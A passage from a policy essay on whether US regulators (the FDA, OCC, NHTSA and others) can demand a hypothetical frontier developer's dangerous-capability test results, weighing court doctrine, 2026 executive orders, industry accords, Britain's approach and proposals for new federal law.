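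The second decision is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had read a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act as letting it push the country's electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The justices were suspicious partly because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old statute, had little expertise in running electricity grids, and was adopting a kind of program that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact.

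A bank supervisor that made all frontier developers test for biological weapons would face the same three objections. Its rule would fail even without them, because it has nothing to do with banking. The supervisor would have a much stronger legal case if it asked Northfield for the existing hacking result because a bank was about to let Kestrel act on the bank's network. Such a request wouldn't involve a question of great importance to the economy, and a court would probably enforce it.

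### The case for asking anyway

Some lawyers think agencies give up too easily. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) say that the response to AI should start with vigorously enforcing existing laws, and that regulators are unsure how to use those laws because they lack guidance.

The best argument for reading these powers broadly for testing data starts with the small burden a request places on the company. Northfield already has the two results, and giving them to an agency that must protect trade secrets doesn't stop Northfield from selling anything. Courts have also given leeway to investigators who are not yet sure of their authority. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Labor Department wanted payroll records from plants that supplied a company's shoe factories. The company objected that the law covered only the factories,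 which had government contracts. The Supreme Court enforced the subpoena without deciding whether the law covered the plants, because the department was entitled to investigate that question first.

A regulator could make the same case about Kestrel. The skill that let it break into a simulated office network might also let it break into a hospital, a bank or a carmaker's servers. Nobody can tell whether the products an agency regulates are safe from Kestrel without knowing how good the model is at hacking. On this view, the network test is relevant to the FDA, the OCC and NHTSA even if no company they regulate ever uses the model.

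The reply is that this reasoning would let every agency demand the biological result, because a pandemic would kill bank customers and drivers too. The lists of companies and products that Congress wrote into these statutes would then limit nothing. *Endicott Johnson* is narrower. The plants in that case belonged to a government contractor and supplied the factories that filled the government's orders, while Northfield might have no connection with banks or cars. A single subpoena also would not require Northfield to report on each new version of Kestrel.

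Even if NHTSA learned that Kestrel could help people plan a dangerous experiment, it could do nothing, because its strongest remedy is a recall of cars.

The broad reading is convincing for a single request for existing cyber test results, where the agency can name the bank, device or car at risk. The argument against it is much stronger for biological results and for regular reports from every developer.

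### What the executive orders do instead

The Trump administration has mostly asked for cooperation. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government up to 30 days of early access. Developers can also work with the government to choose which partners should have the model early, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

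Kestrel succeeded at seven of ten break-ins, so it might well qualify under the order. Government testers could then measure its hacking ability themselves rather than rely on Northfield's summary. But qualification depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking. Northfield could also decline to take part.

The Congressional Research Service lists similar weaknesses. Major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the testing public.

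The order gives sectoral regulators no new power, and a closing section leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged. It assigns the work on frontier models mainly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. It does not mention the FDA, NHTSA, the Federal Reserve or the OCC, although the OCC is part of the Treasury. Rural hospitals and community banks may get help with access to defensive tools, including frontier models, but their regulators get no new right to ask questions.

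The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check which models the government planned to test or what it would do if a model performed alarmingly well in testing.

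Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could also compel companies to act. On June 12, Anthropic announced that it had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that it did so to comply with a government directive to keep foreign nationals from using them. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone. The summary of Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls these controls "unprecedented". The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

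On paper, the directive did not contradict the June 2 order, because the order does not authorize mandatory licensing but leaves export controls untouched. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a good reason to volunteer. But this leverage depends on what officials want at the time, and it gives neither developers nor the public a clear rule about which tests to run.

Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, gives sectoral regulators no new power to demand data. It leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), renames AI and tells the President's science adviser to draft a new legal definition for Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports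 a deadline of 60 days, which fell on November 28. A new definition could change which systems some federal laws cover, but only if Congress enacts it.

On the same day, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

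The vice president presented this as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to trusting the companies so much to police themselves and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

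The audit reports go to the company's own board, so no regulator sees them automatically. Once a report exists, however, a subpoena can reach it. If an auditor wrote that Northfield's controls on Kestrel did not work, the SEC might demand the report to check what Northfield had told its investors, and bank supervisors might want the parts that concerned the bank.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

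The White House wants Congress to build on existing agencies. *Executive Order 14365* (2025) called for a national policy framework for AI, and the legislative recommendations that followed in March 2026 advised Congress not to create a new rulemaking body. The recommendations favored industry-led standards and regulators with expertise in their own fields. Much of industry agrees, particularly companies that already answer to a regulator, such as the device makers AdvaMed represents.

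There are good reasons for this approach. The FDA knows how to judge a stroke detector and would do it better than a general AI agency. Mistakes in assessing loans and mistakes in driving call for different tests, even if the same model makes both. Separate regulators for the software and its users would also get in each other's way. But expertise in Kestrel's regulated uses doesn't help with dangers that can arise without them, such as a criminal asking the chatbot for help with an attack.

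Britain has tried this approach since March 2023, when the government published a white paper with five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, communications and finance, to apply the principles with the powers they had, and passed no new law. In February 2024, it announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. The government considered giving regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account, but decided to wait.

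The results were mixed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises the approach as adaptable and grounded in context, but says many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise they need. It also says frontier AI may require a more centralized approach to find new public safety risks. Even when Parliament created a new power over critical suppliers to the financial system, the Treasury was slow to use it.

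The British government came to a similar view of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models with developers' cooperation but has no legal power to require it. In July 2024, a new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. At one stage, its planned bill would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned the institute into a separate public body. By early December 2026, Parliament had not passed such a law. If Northfield were British, it could therefore still keep Kestrel's results to itself.

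Britain is an imperfect guide to the United States, because American agencies such as NHTSA and the FDA often have strong powers of their own. But weak regulators were only part of the cause of the gap in Britain. More money and staff would have helped the medicines regulator test medical software, but would not have given it a reason to examine a model that nobody was using in medicine.

### A common power to demand data

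Another group would keep the sectoral regulators and give them better tools. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, a Georgetown report from July 2026, says that agencies lack the authority to inspect opaque algorithmic systems. Alex Engler proposed a remedy in 2023 in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*.

Engler would give a list of agencies the same subpoena power over algorithms that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The agencies could demand data, code, documentation and the model itself, and could interview the people who built it. They could question developers and vendors as well as the companies that use the system. This would solve a problem for agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which cannot directly enforce discrimination law against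 a company that sells a biased hiring tool.

An agency could also write rules for a whole category of systems if it showed that the category put people's opportunities or access to services at risk, affected many people, and fell within the agency's existing authority. It could meet the second condition by showing that the systems affected more than 25% of a particular group, such as the people in one occupation. The rules could require tests before and after deployment and make companies keep their data and models for a set period.

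Under Engler's proposal, if a bank used Kestrel for lending, the bank's supervisors could subpoena Northfield's lending tests directly, without having to settle who was providing a service to whom. But an agency could use the subpoena only for a system with a significant effect on something it already regulates. An unreleased Kestrel affects nobody's loan or job, and a biological evaluation is unrelated to lending or employment. Engler designed the proposal for decisions about people, and the suggested list of agencies leaves out NHTSA and the FAA.

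Engler also acknowledges that rules can take years, that new kinds of system would arrive before the rules did, and that the proposal does not give agencies more staff. Engler thinks a full update of civil rights and consumer protection law would be better but may be politically impossible.

### A law aimed at frontier developers

If a law covered the developer, regulators would not have to wait for a product. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, made an early version of this argument, calling for dedicated guardrails on frontier models on top of sector-specific regulation because these models develop new abilities unpredictably. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, instead of particular models or uses. It notes that American law already treats banks and insurers this way, since their products also change quickly. Under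 such a law, an agency could ask Northfield about Kestrel in January, just as an OCC examiner can ask a bank about a loan model it hasn't started using.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers would have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, add safeguards if they found any, and publish information about the results. The government would set the standards, and would check compliance itself until a reliable market for private auditors existed. ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, which is a good reason not to rely on the September accord alone.

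Some frontier developers do not want to be left to existing regulators either. According to ARI, the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws. A single federal law would suit a company that would otherwise have to comply with several state laws. ARI wants any federal law to override state laws only narrowly, and only if the federal requirements are strong.

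The three approaches would give regulators very different access to Northfield's results.

| Approach | Before release | After a bank starts using Kestrel for loans | Biological results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators, by use | Nobody can ask | Supervisors can ask the bank, and probably Northfield | Out of reach |
| Engler's common subpoena power | Nobody can ask | Supervisors can clearly ask Northfield about lending | Out of reach |
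| A law on frontier developers | The agency Congress chooses can ask | That agency and the bank's supervisors can ask | Within reach if the law covers them |

A new law would avoid most of the trouble with *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine, because Congress would have clearly authorized the agency's power. It could still be challenged on other grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that laws restricting the development or release of models could face lawsuits over free speech, administrative procedure and the Fourteenth Amendment, and that a government approval system could raise due process questions. A law that only required Northfield to report its results confidentially would probably carry less legal risk than one that let an agency block Kestrel's release, because the company could still publish and sell the model. But an agency that could only read the reports would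 have no power to act on the 35%.
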